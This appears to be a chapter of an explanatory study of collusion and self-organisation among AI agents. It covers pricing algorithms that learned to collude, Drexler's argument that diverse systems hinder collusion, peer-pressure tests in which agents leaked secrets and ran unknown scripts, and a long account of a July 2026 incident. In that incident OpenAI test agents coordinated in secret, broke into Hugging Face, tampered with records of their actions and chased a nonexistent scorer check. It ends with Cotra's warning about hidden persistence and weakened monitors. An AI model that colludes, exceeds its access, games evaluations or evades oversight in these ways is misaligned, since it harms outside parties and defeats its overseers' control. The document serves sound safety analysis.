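Speed makes collusion easier, though. Sellers who value next year at 0.95 of this year, and who set prices once a year, can sustain a cartel of at most 20. If they set prices every day and see one another's prices by the next day, the same yearly patience gives a daily δ of about 0.99986, enough for a cartel of about 7,000. The limit depends on how long a seller can profit from cheating before the others notice. If they need k periods to notice, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Software that checks rivals' prices every minute therefore removes much of the protection that large numbers give against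 collusion, unless cheating is hard to see.

The formula shows only that collusion could last once it has started. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs can learn to collude. Each program set one seller's price in a simulated market. The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and remembered only the last period's prices. They tried different prices and gradually favoured those that had earned more profit. After an average of about 850,000 periods, pairs of programs settled on prices that typically gave them 70 to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned.

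High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its price too, and over the next few periods both returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then resume cooperating, without being instructed to do either.

Collusion was harder with more sellers. The gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. These programs had a δ of 0.95, which by the formula is high enough to sustain collusion among 20 sellers. The formula does not apply exactly, because the products in the simulation were not identical, but the drop suggests that learning to collude becomes difficult with far fewer sellers than the formula allows.

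In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for competing sellers. The instructions told each seller's model to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Pairs of sellers reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, so language models don't need 850,000 rounds of practice to do this. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the models that lower prices usually sell more units. The models' written plans included statements about wanting to avoid price wars.

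*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a related experiment in which language-model agents learned to divide markets among themselves without being told to. It also cites evidence that a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions can fail when collusion is profitable, and that outside enforcement works better. Tacit collusion between a few AI sellers is thus well established in simulation, but none of these results covers a market with a hundred sellers.

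### When the members want the same thing

The cartel condition assumes that a seller cares only about its own profit. Suppose instead that each member gives weight w to the others' profits, where w = 0 is complete selfishness and w = 1 means caring about every member equally. A traitor still gains M once, but while the cartel lasts it now values the other members' shares as well as its own. The same steps as before lead to

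δ ≥ (1 − w)(1 − 1/n)

| Members | Only own profit counts | Others count half | All count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0 |

If each member values the others' payoffs as much as its own, it never has a reason to betray them, however impatient it is and however large the group. Even if each member gives the others' payoffs half the weight of its own, a hundred members can cooperate about as easily as two selfish sellers. AI agents that share a goal therefore avoid the limit that makes large human cartels fragile. It is enough that each agent's training or instructions give it a reason to care whether the group succeeds.

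Developers have begun to deliberately give AI systems a reason to act together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports an explanation from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this behaviour very difficult to train, which suggests that connecting enough agents does not by itself produce skilled cooperation, at least with the models of the past few years. But once a model has the habit of cooperating, so does every copy of it, including copies that meet where nobody wanted them to cooperate.

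Letting agents work together has commercial appeal. Anthropic gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and the shared goal of finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the agents could choose where to look, specialise, share tools and review one another's findings. They found many flaws that agents with separate assignments had missed. The separate agents also found flaws that the group had missed, and the two sets overlapped surprisingly little. A shared goal does not guarantee competence. The 50 agents in the Minecraft colony also had one, but four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a fertiliser operator.

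### Drexler's case for diversity

Designers who don't trust a powerful AI system might ask a second system to check its answers, but this fails if the two collude. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler listed conditions that help or hinder collusion and argued that designers can easily create the ones that hinder it. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* in 2025 and added communication to the list.

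| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems that must join | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plot can still succeed | The plot fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Varied, some of them opposed |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | One-off, and mostly hidden |
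| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Ordinary good engineering already favours the right-hand column. To get better answers, a designer will use several different systems to make proposals and several others to look for faults in them, and any one of these critics can spoil a deception. The designer can also start each system from the same saved state every time, so that it does not remember earlier rounds and so cannot build up an understanding with the others. The designer can give each system only the information its task requires. Drexler concludes that adding more untrustworthy systems can make the whole more trustworthy.

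A plot is harder to keep secret when it involves more systems. If each of 100 systems independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot each day, the plot has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying secret for one day and less than a 1% chance of staying secret for five days.

The result depends on two assumptions, both from Drexler's own list. A plot that needs only 10 of the 100 systems, and can be hidden from the others, stays secret 90% of the time. If the 100 systems are copies of only five models, and copies of one model always make the same choice, there are only five chances of exposure, so the plot stays secret 95% of the time even though all 100 take part.

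#### Could clever systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the argument in a public exchange with Drexler. He thought it was hubris to expect a human arrangement to stop 20 systems much more intelligent than people from cooperating if they would all benefit. The systems might not need to communicate, because each could consider the range of minds it was likely to be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them would do the same. People could not join this bargain, because they cannot read the systems' reasoning well enough to know which promises would be kept.

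Drexler had partly anticipated this. He argued that systems able to infer so much about one another would also infer that some of the others were judges and competitors with different abilities and roles, and would correctly conclude that a joint deception was risky. Yudkowsky answered that any two systems have something to gain from a deal unless their goals are exact opposites. Creating a critic that always prefers exposing a plot to joining it would require far more control over AI goals than current training gives designers.

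So the disagreement is largely about whether people can give an AI system the goal of catching the others. Drexler argues only that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, which is a more limited claim than his critics sometimes suppose. A single example of systems colluding therefore cannot refute him.

Yudkowsky's objection is weak for sub-human systems, as he largely acknowledged. He accepted that people could probably get relatively weak systems not to cooperate, and doubted only that such systems would be useful enough to protect anyone from the stronger ones that would follow. Systems that cannot reliably finish a day's office work are unlikely to bargain without communicating, by simulating one another's minds. But they can act together in cruder ways. Copies of a model can make the same choice because they are copies, and agents can imitate one another.

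#### Shared training and correlated failure

Models from different companies have a lot in common. Developers train them on much of the same public text, with similar methods, and sometimes on one another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A team of AI critics from five companies may therefore provide fewer than five independent checks, and this problem could get worse as models improve.

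A correlated failure occurs when the same mistake or bad behaviour appears in many systems at once because they share a model, training data or incentives. The systems don't need to communicate or plan. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* describes an informal example from Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI. The company set up five towns, each with ten agents and identical starting conditions. Four towns used a single model family each, and the fifth mixed them.

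All ten agents in the town of Claude models survived for 16 days without a recorded crime, and they agreed on 98% of their votes. The GPT-5 Mini agents were peaceful but never worked out how to earn the energy they needed, and all ten died within a week. The Grok town collapsed after four days and 183 crimes, and the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days. These figures are weak evidence about which model is best, because each family had only one run. They do illustrate how a population of near-copies can fail together, since in a human town somebody would probably have worked out how to get food.

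Drexler would count ten copies of a model as one source of information, not ten. This is sensible advice for a designer, but following it costs a company more than buying a thousand copies of the cheapest adequate model.

### Conventions and roles without a designer

Collusion usually requires members to settle on the same plan. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether language models can do this without a leader. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last few encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger population. A single name still came to dominate in groups of 24 or more agents.

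The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. With some models, agents with no memory showed no clear preference between two names, yet populations of the same agents settled on one name far more often than the other. The effects of small chance successes, and of how the models responded to them, added up over many encounters. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed which name the group would favour.

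The researchers then added agents that always chose a rival name. Once there were enough of them, all the other agents switched to that name. The share needed ranged from about 2% of the population to about two-thirds, depending on the model and the strength of the existing convention. In the most easily swayed populations, someone who controlled one agent in 50 could change what all the others did. This weakens the protection that Drexler expects from large numbers, because the other 49 agents are not plotting, so there is no plot to expose. It also makes the two dangers compared here harder to tell apart, because a person could be using the one agent to steer the rest.

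Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a different kind of order, in which members do different things that fit together. A group of agents had to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. They had no assigned roles and could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent responds to "too high" by lowering its guess, the group overshoots, so it does better if some agents adjust and others hold steady.

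Riedl used information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, to measure whether the agents together predicted the group's future better than they did separately. Without extra instructions, groups showed some joint structure but little useful coordination. Giving each agent a personality produced stable differences between them. These differences began to complement one another only when the instructions also asked agents to think about what the others might do. The roles arose without being assigned, but an instruction written by a person made them useful. This fits Brown's remark that cooperation is hard to train.

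### How agents give in to their peers

An agent that isn't trying to collude might still break a rule because other agents ask it to. AE Studio, a software company, tested this during an internal hackathon in 2026. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that the company gave nine coding agents a faulty pricing service to repair and a secret token to protect. The agents could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but they had to post the token and run an unknown installation script to get in.

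In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. The researchers told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes another test, in which the instructions did not mention the forum. In 49 runs, 80% of the agents opened it anyway and 59% signed up, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

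The forum offered something valuable in return for the token, so the agents in the trials may have been trading secrets for help more than yielding to social pressure. Viljami Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, separated the two in an experiment described in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent on a finance team needed a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. The correct response was to report that it was stuck. Before each step, the agent read a board of updates from ten teammates, but Laurmaa's team had written all the updates in advance.

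Violations fell from 33% to between 9 and 17% when teammates argued for breaking the rule, whether by insisting that the restriction no longer applied, offering reasons for ignoring it or asking for a favour in return for earlier help. Teammates' example was far more effective at getting the agent to break the rule. In a separate series, it did so in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind about complying, and in 98% when eight did. Across more than 400 violations, the agent never gave its teammates' behaviour as a reason.

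Check Point sells security products, and its team tuned the scenario so that the agent began close to undecided, which makes any influence look large. Even so, the result suggests how a group of agents could start breaking a rule without any of them planning it or persuading the others. If one agent breaks the rule and the others can see it, each of them becomes more likely to do the same, and every agent that does adds to the pressure on the rest. A supervisor who checks the agents' messages for arguments, or their stated reasons for mentions of peer pressure, may find neither.

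The AE Studio results are more encouraging about confession. All 43 agents that gave away the token admitted it when asked, although only eight had volunteered it. Of the 117 that ran the script, 109 admitted it and 15 had volunteered it. (These totals are too high for the 181 trials alone, so they apparently include other runs.) The 13% rate of voluntary confession for the script is far higher than the 1% in the earlier calculation. If ten agents confessed independently at the 13% rate, at least one would confess about 75% of the time. But these agents were reporting their own finished actions to their own users, and the rate may be different for a joint plan that is still under way.

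#### When variety makes things worse

In AE Studio's tests, GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials, while most of the leaked secrets came from two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. This variation between models would help Drexler's designer, because a plot that needed every model would fail when GPT-6.1-Sol refused.

Diversity would not help the owner of the secret. Suppose ten agents all know it and each has a 15% chance of leaking it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If they always act alike, it is 15%. A company would have been safer with ten copies of the model that refused than with a mixture of ten models. Diversity protects people against harms that need everyone's cooperation, such as a false set of accounts that has to get past several auditors. But it increases the risk of harms that need only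 one weak member, such as a stolen password or many of the steps in breaking into a computer network.

### Agents on the open internet

Most of the safeguards on Drexler's list need somebody in charge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides multi-agent systems by how much common governance they have. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may operate in an open environment, on public infrastructure with no central authority. One designer can decide which models take part, what information each has and which others it can contact only in the first setting. An open environment may contain more varied agents, but nobody has arranged them so that some check the others.

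Moltbook looked like the first large test of such an environment. It opened in January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Within days it had a claimed membership of about 1.5 million agents. Some appeared to found a religion, and others discussed how to talk without humans reading. Many observers thought the agents were organising themselves into a society.

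Much of it was human work. In early February 2026, the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to the public. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use timing to tell which agents were acting alone and which were being prompted by people. Many of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, so Li took steady gaps between posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular gaps as a sign of human prompting. Li could not trace any of six widely noticed episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing pointed to human involvement, one showed a mixed pattern, and two had too little history to judge. Four accounts had produced about a third of all comments.

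The timing of posts can mislead in both directions. An agent that posts on schedule may be following its owner's instruction to start a religion, and agents that reply to one another at odd moments could look human. Li's findings are still enough to show that Moltbook's most striking episodes are poor evidence of self-organisation. Even genuine posts would be hard to interpret, because models trained on decades of human internet forums will produce forum-like behaviour, including cults, when someone puts them on a forum.

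Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell why a pattern arose by watching a population of agents, because the site's design, the similarity of the models, human intervention and timing may all have contributed. They propose recreating such patterns in controlled conditions and varying one cause at a time. To study herding, in which agents converge on the same items because others have, they built a small simulated site modelled on Moltbook, where they can vary the number of visible likes separately from an item's position in the feed.

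A less famous site offers better evidence. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents roughly 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The investigators believe the agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and were allowed to read the internet but not write on it. The agents found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share techniques for getting round their restrictions. The investigators consider this separate from the swarm that attacked an outside company in July 2026. They could read the agents' posts but not their private reasoning, so the agents' motives are uncertain.

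The cartel condition did not prevent coordination here, because an agent that posts an answer loses little or nothing when another agent uses it. The agents also met nearly all the conditions that Drexler's table lists as helping collusion. They came from one company, had similar tasks, and could all read the same page and see what the others had done. No human audience seems to have encouraged them, as the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. But only one company's agents took part, so that company could stop them. A day after OpenAI employees found out, activity on the wiki collapsed, probably because OpenAI intervened. If the agents had belonged to 17,000 owners, as Moltbook's did, nobody could have done the same.

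## What did OpenAI's self-organised agents show in July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and set up joint projects with coordinators, assignments and rules. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied some private data, although no human had told them to.

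Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's longer technical report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed events from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both accounts report that the agents broke the rules of their test, entered systems without permission and tried to tamper with records of their own actions, but only the outside investigators report that some of the tampering worked.

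### How isolated agents became a group

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent had little reason to look further if its task was solvable, but one with an impossible task kept trying other approaches. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed it, the more likely it was to come across other agents.

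On the evening of 8 July, one such agent left a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Newcomers wrote excitedly in their reasoning about having found other agents. The agent that started the board apparently did not realise it had done so, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

Agents had built a similar board before. They had been leaving notes for one another during training since May, and OpenAI erased the notes in early July while repairing an outage. The managers handling the outage did not realise that agents were using the notes to cooperate. Agents were communicating again two days after the repair.

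No one designed the group of agents that formed in July, but OpenAI's training had prepared them to work together. The company had trained the model behind most of the activity to persist at hard tasks and to work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI later found that when this tool was switched off during training, the model had sometimes improvised its own communication channels, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

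The agents on the board were also a small and unusual minority. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, about 94% never took part. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The investigation found that of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack, but these agents were therefore not a random sample of OpenAI's agents.

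### Coordinators, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of findings, and the newcomer took over the research. It reasoned that it should delegate work and not own everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other agents took the lead in coordinating the attack. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

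This was considerable influence, but not command of the whole group. The board resembled a research forum with a few energetic organisers, and most messages did not assign work. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages and asked for something in 19,000, while fewer than 4,000 were mainly about coordination.

Agents that shared files and equipment kept interfering with one another's work, so they developed rules. An agent could use HOLD to ask others to leave something alone or VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was in charge of a shared item. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate considered what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, received no veto and put its copy in place. When the owner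 returned, it thanked the teammate.

The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Some agents ignored holds and overwrote one another's work. Another agent complained that a peer's programs were blocking its queue and that the peer had ignored requests to pause.

New practices could still spread without anyone imposing them. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea, and this time others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages, although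 one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. Earlier experiments had shown that language models can settle on a shared name without a leader, whereas these agents settled on conventions that solved problems they had run into themselves.

### Sacrifice, pressure and refusal

Some of the group's projects needed experiments that could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing the test. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents with little budget left. One volunteer had to accept what the others called "permadeath". Another promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter urged it to honour its commitment, arguing that the result could "save hundreds". The agent reasoned that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget but that it was fair to go, and it seems to have gone ahead. In an earlier experiment,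 a volunteer never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer to their task, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent proposed one type of experiment but abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit.

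Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and very few explicit trades. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their knowledge as their runs were ending. They behaved as if they valued other agents' success, and even a large group can hold together when its members behave this way.

Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using its illegitimate access. A third wanted to email a real researcher to ask for a private dataset, and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent obeyed. The group's rules could therefore restrain its members as well as direct them.

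Far more often, agents noted that the attack lay outside their task and continued. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Laurmaa's experiment on peer pressure, the agent never gave its teammates' example as a reason for breaking a rule, but here at least one agent did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did alert one. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one.

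### A test they could already have passed

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of the board's creation, they could produce the correct flag for any task, though not by the method the instructions required. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the automatic scorer would check their method. Most of the group's later work aimed to get past this check, and many agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about it.

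The investigators had an AI system tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail. The table shows the main motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
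| Resources or access that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents were following an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. The rest could work together without orders or altruism because they faced the same obstacle and expected the same information to help. Two-thirds also wanted generally useful resources, which in Bales's terms is "power to". Nothing in either account suggests they wanted power over people.

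The check the agents anticipated did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had and received full marks. OpenAI concludes that they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

### How it ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July (UTC), a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analyst ranked as the attack's main coordinators had gone. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they do not know which process or why. The attack had also produced little useful information about the scorer. Activity had therefore already dropped sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

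The collapse shows that the group depended on runs that OpenAI was paying for, so an operator can stop such a group if it finds out in time. But nothing suggests that OpenAI stopped these runs because of the attack, which it did not yet know its agents were carrying out. On 27 June, an alert had led its staff to an earlier message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

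The material that the agents had stored remained after their runs ended, and later agents used it. After 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing messages as the earlier agents had. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

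The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

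The investigators obtained most of the relevant data. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had. Interpreting the data was harder. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, so the investigators relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse them. These agents missed data, reported differences that did not exist and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The number of messages is therefore more certain than any claim about the motives or skill of the agents being studied.

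There was also no comparison with agents working alone. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. They add in a footnote that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. A group does have one advantage over a single agent, because when an experiment ends the run of the agent that performs it, only another agent can use the result.

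Anderson cites tests by Anthropic in which groups of agents and agents working separately found similar numbers of security flaws for the same amount of computing. He thinks real attacks reward parallel work more, since a group can do more before defenders respond. The incident proves that agents can organise themselves and carry out a serious attack, but not that they needed to organise to succeed.

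### A crowd of near-copies

About 95% of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and ran on one company's computers. This AI ecology had little diversity, and it met most of the conditions that Drexler lists as making collusion easier. The investigators noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense of, perhaps because the writer and reader were copies of the same model doing similar work.

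The case therefore provides little evidence about whether agents with different owners and opposed interests would work together, and more about what can happen when a company runs thousands of copies of one model. There is a little evidence that this is not unique to OpenAI. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, though he considers that incident less serious.

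The agents' conduct suggests that they were sub-human, in the sense of lacking a competent person's breadth and reliability, though neither account includes a broad test of the research model. They found previously unknown security flaws, which few people can do. But they also spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist, and made confident predictions about their own computers that soon proved wrong. A competent employee would normally tell someone if an assignment was impossible.

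*Glimpses of superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the group as an emerging collective intelligence, while OpenAI describes it as a swarm that was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". In either case, the group was not patchwork AGI, because near-copies can do little to fill one another's gaps. The mistaken belief about the scorer spread through the group along with its discoveries. The members gave one another a shared memory, extra labour and a way to continue work after individual runs ended.

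### Where the goal came from

In its explanation, OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and "agents adopting goals from one another". Some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and worked on whatever might help the group. One observed that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Another stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems, and a peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, which left them open to manipulation.

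Companies may train agents to take instructions from a coordinating agent, which could explain why OpenAI's agents treated requests on the board as instructions. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, but the investigators could not look into this.

An agent can adopt a goal from another agent without the group having invented a new one. OpenAI gave the agents a task, and training had rewarded success. When the task proved impossible, they tried to pass the test by other means, then to learn about the scorer, and then to gain access to places that might hold that information. Each aim served the one before it. By the end, an agent could be working on a project that no human had requested and that would not improve its own score. The group had devised these projects itself, but their purpose still came from the test.

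Anderson argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they have more reason to recruit. Such goals may also spread more readily within a group, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. He accepts that this incident is mixed evidence, because the group kept to the modest aim of doing well in a cybersecurity test. He based his commentary on a talk OpenAI gave on 5 August, before the full investigations appeared, but the investigations' findings about motive support him on this point.

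### Cotra's warning and more cautious readings

Cotra drew a more alarming conclusion in her own commentary. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up the answers, to a full AI takeover. Her reasons were the number of agents, their cooperation, the length and ambition of their projects, and their willingness to deceive. After another jump of that size, she argued, agents might try to keep a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company. She expected the most capable agents to be able to do this within about six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same AI systems.

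OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which several unusual conditions coincided: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The agents also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In its preliminary experiments, the normal product set-up reduced agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting the incident as an outlier, though it also calls it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July before the investigations, described it as a textbook case of an AI trying too hard to succeed at its task.

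Cotra's "halfway" is a judgement, and what remains may differ in kind from what the agents did. A takeover would require goals that last beyond a test, sustained concealment from people, and computing power that the developer cannot withdraw. These agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, and their attack faded once many of their runs had ended. Cotra replies that they could have hidden much better if they had wanted to fool people instead of an automatic scorer. That is plausible, but the incident did not test it.

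The "outlier" reading is also unconvincing, because hard tasks, long runs and models trained to cooperate are all becoming more common, and OpenAI's agents improvised message boards repeatedly between May and July. Anderson's account fits the evidence better than either reading. He argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same, even if none of them has a lasting hostile goal. If he is right, evidence that a model has no long-term plan against its developers is only weak evidence that a company can safely run thousands of copies of it in the same systems.

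## Could people lose control to a system in which no part seeks it?

OpenAI's agents worked together towards a shared aim, but firms in a market usually have none, and each may only want to keep its customers. If that means handing decisions to software, and every firm does it, people could lose influence over the economy even though no firm or program tried to take it from them. Every program could be doing what its owner asked, so there might not even be a fault to repair.

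Systems such as corporations and markets already produce results that none of their members chose. Several writers have used these examples to predict what large numbers of AI systems might do.

### Corporations as artificial agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be a group agent, with beliefs that can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three directors agree that they should close a factory only if its emissions are dangerous and a filter would not fix the problem.

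| Director | Are the emissions dangerous? | Would a filter fail to fix them? | Close the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on every question separately, it accepts both reasons for closing the factory and then keeps it open, which breaks its own rule. It can avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting what follows from them, but then it closes a factory that two of its three directors would have kept open. List and Pettit conclude that a group cannot both keep its positions consistent and always follow the majority view of its members.

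In a talk to a hackers' conference in Leipzig in December 2017, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross likened corporations to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal (Mishra, *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, 2025). Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) summarises his view that corporations are "slow AIs", machines that people built to maximise one kind of growth above all moral considerations. On this view, technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears about the companies they nominally command. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, made a similar comparison in a BuzzFeed News essay that month. He added that corporations lack insight, the ability to recognise what they are doing and ask whether they should stop.

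Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should think of a large model as something like a market or a bureaucracy, and that neither models nor markets are good examples of agents. A price condenses a lot of information about production into one number, so a buyer can act without knowing how anyone made the product. A bureaucracy condenses information about people into categories, and a large model condenses a huge body of text. All three leave out information, which can do harm. Before 2008, for example, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

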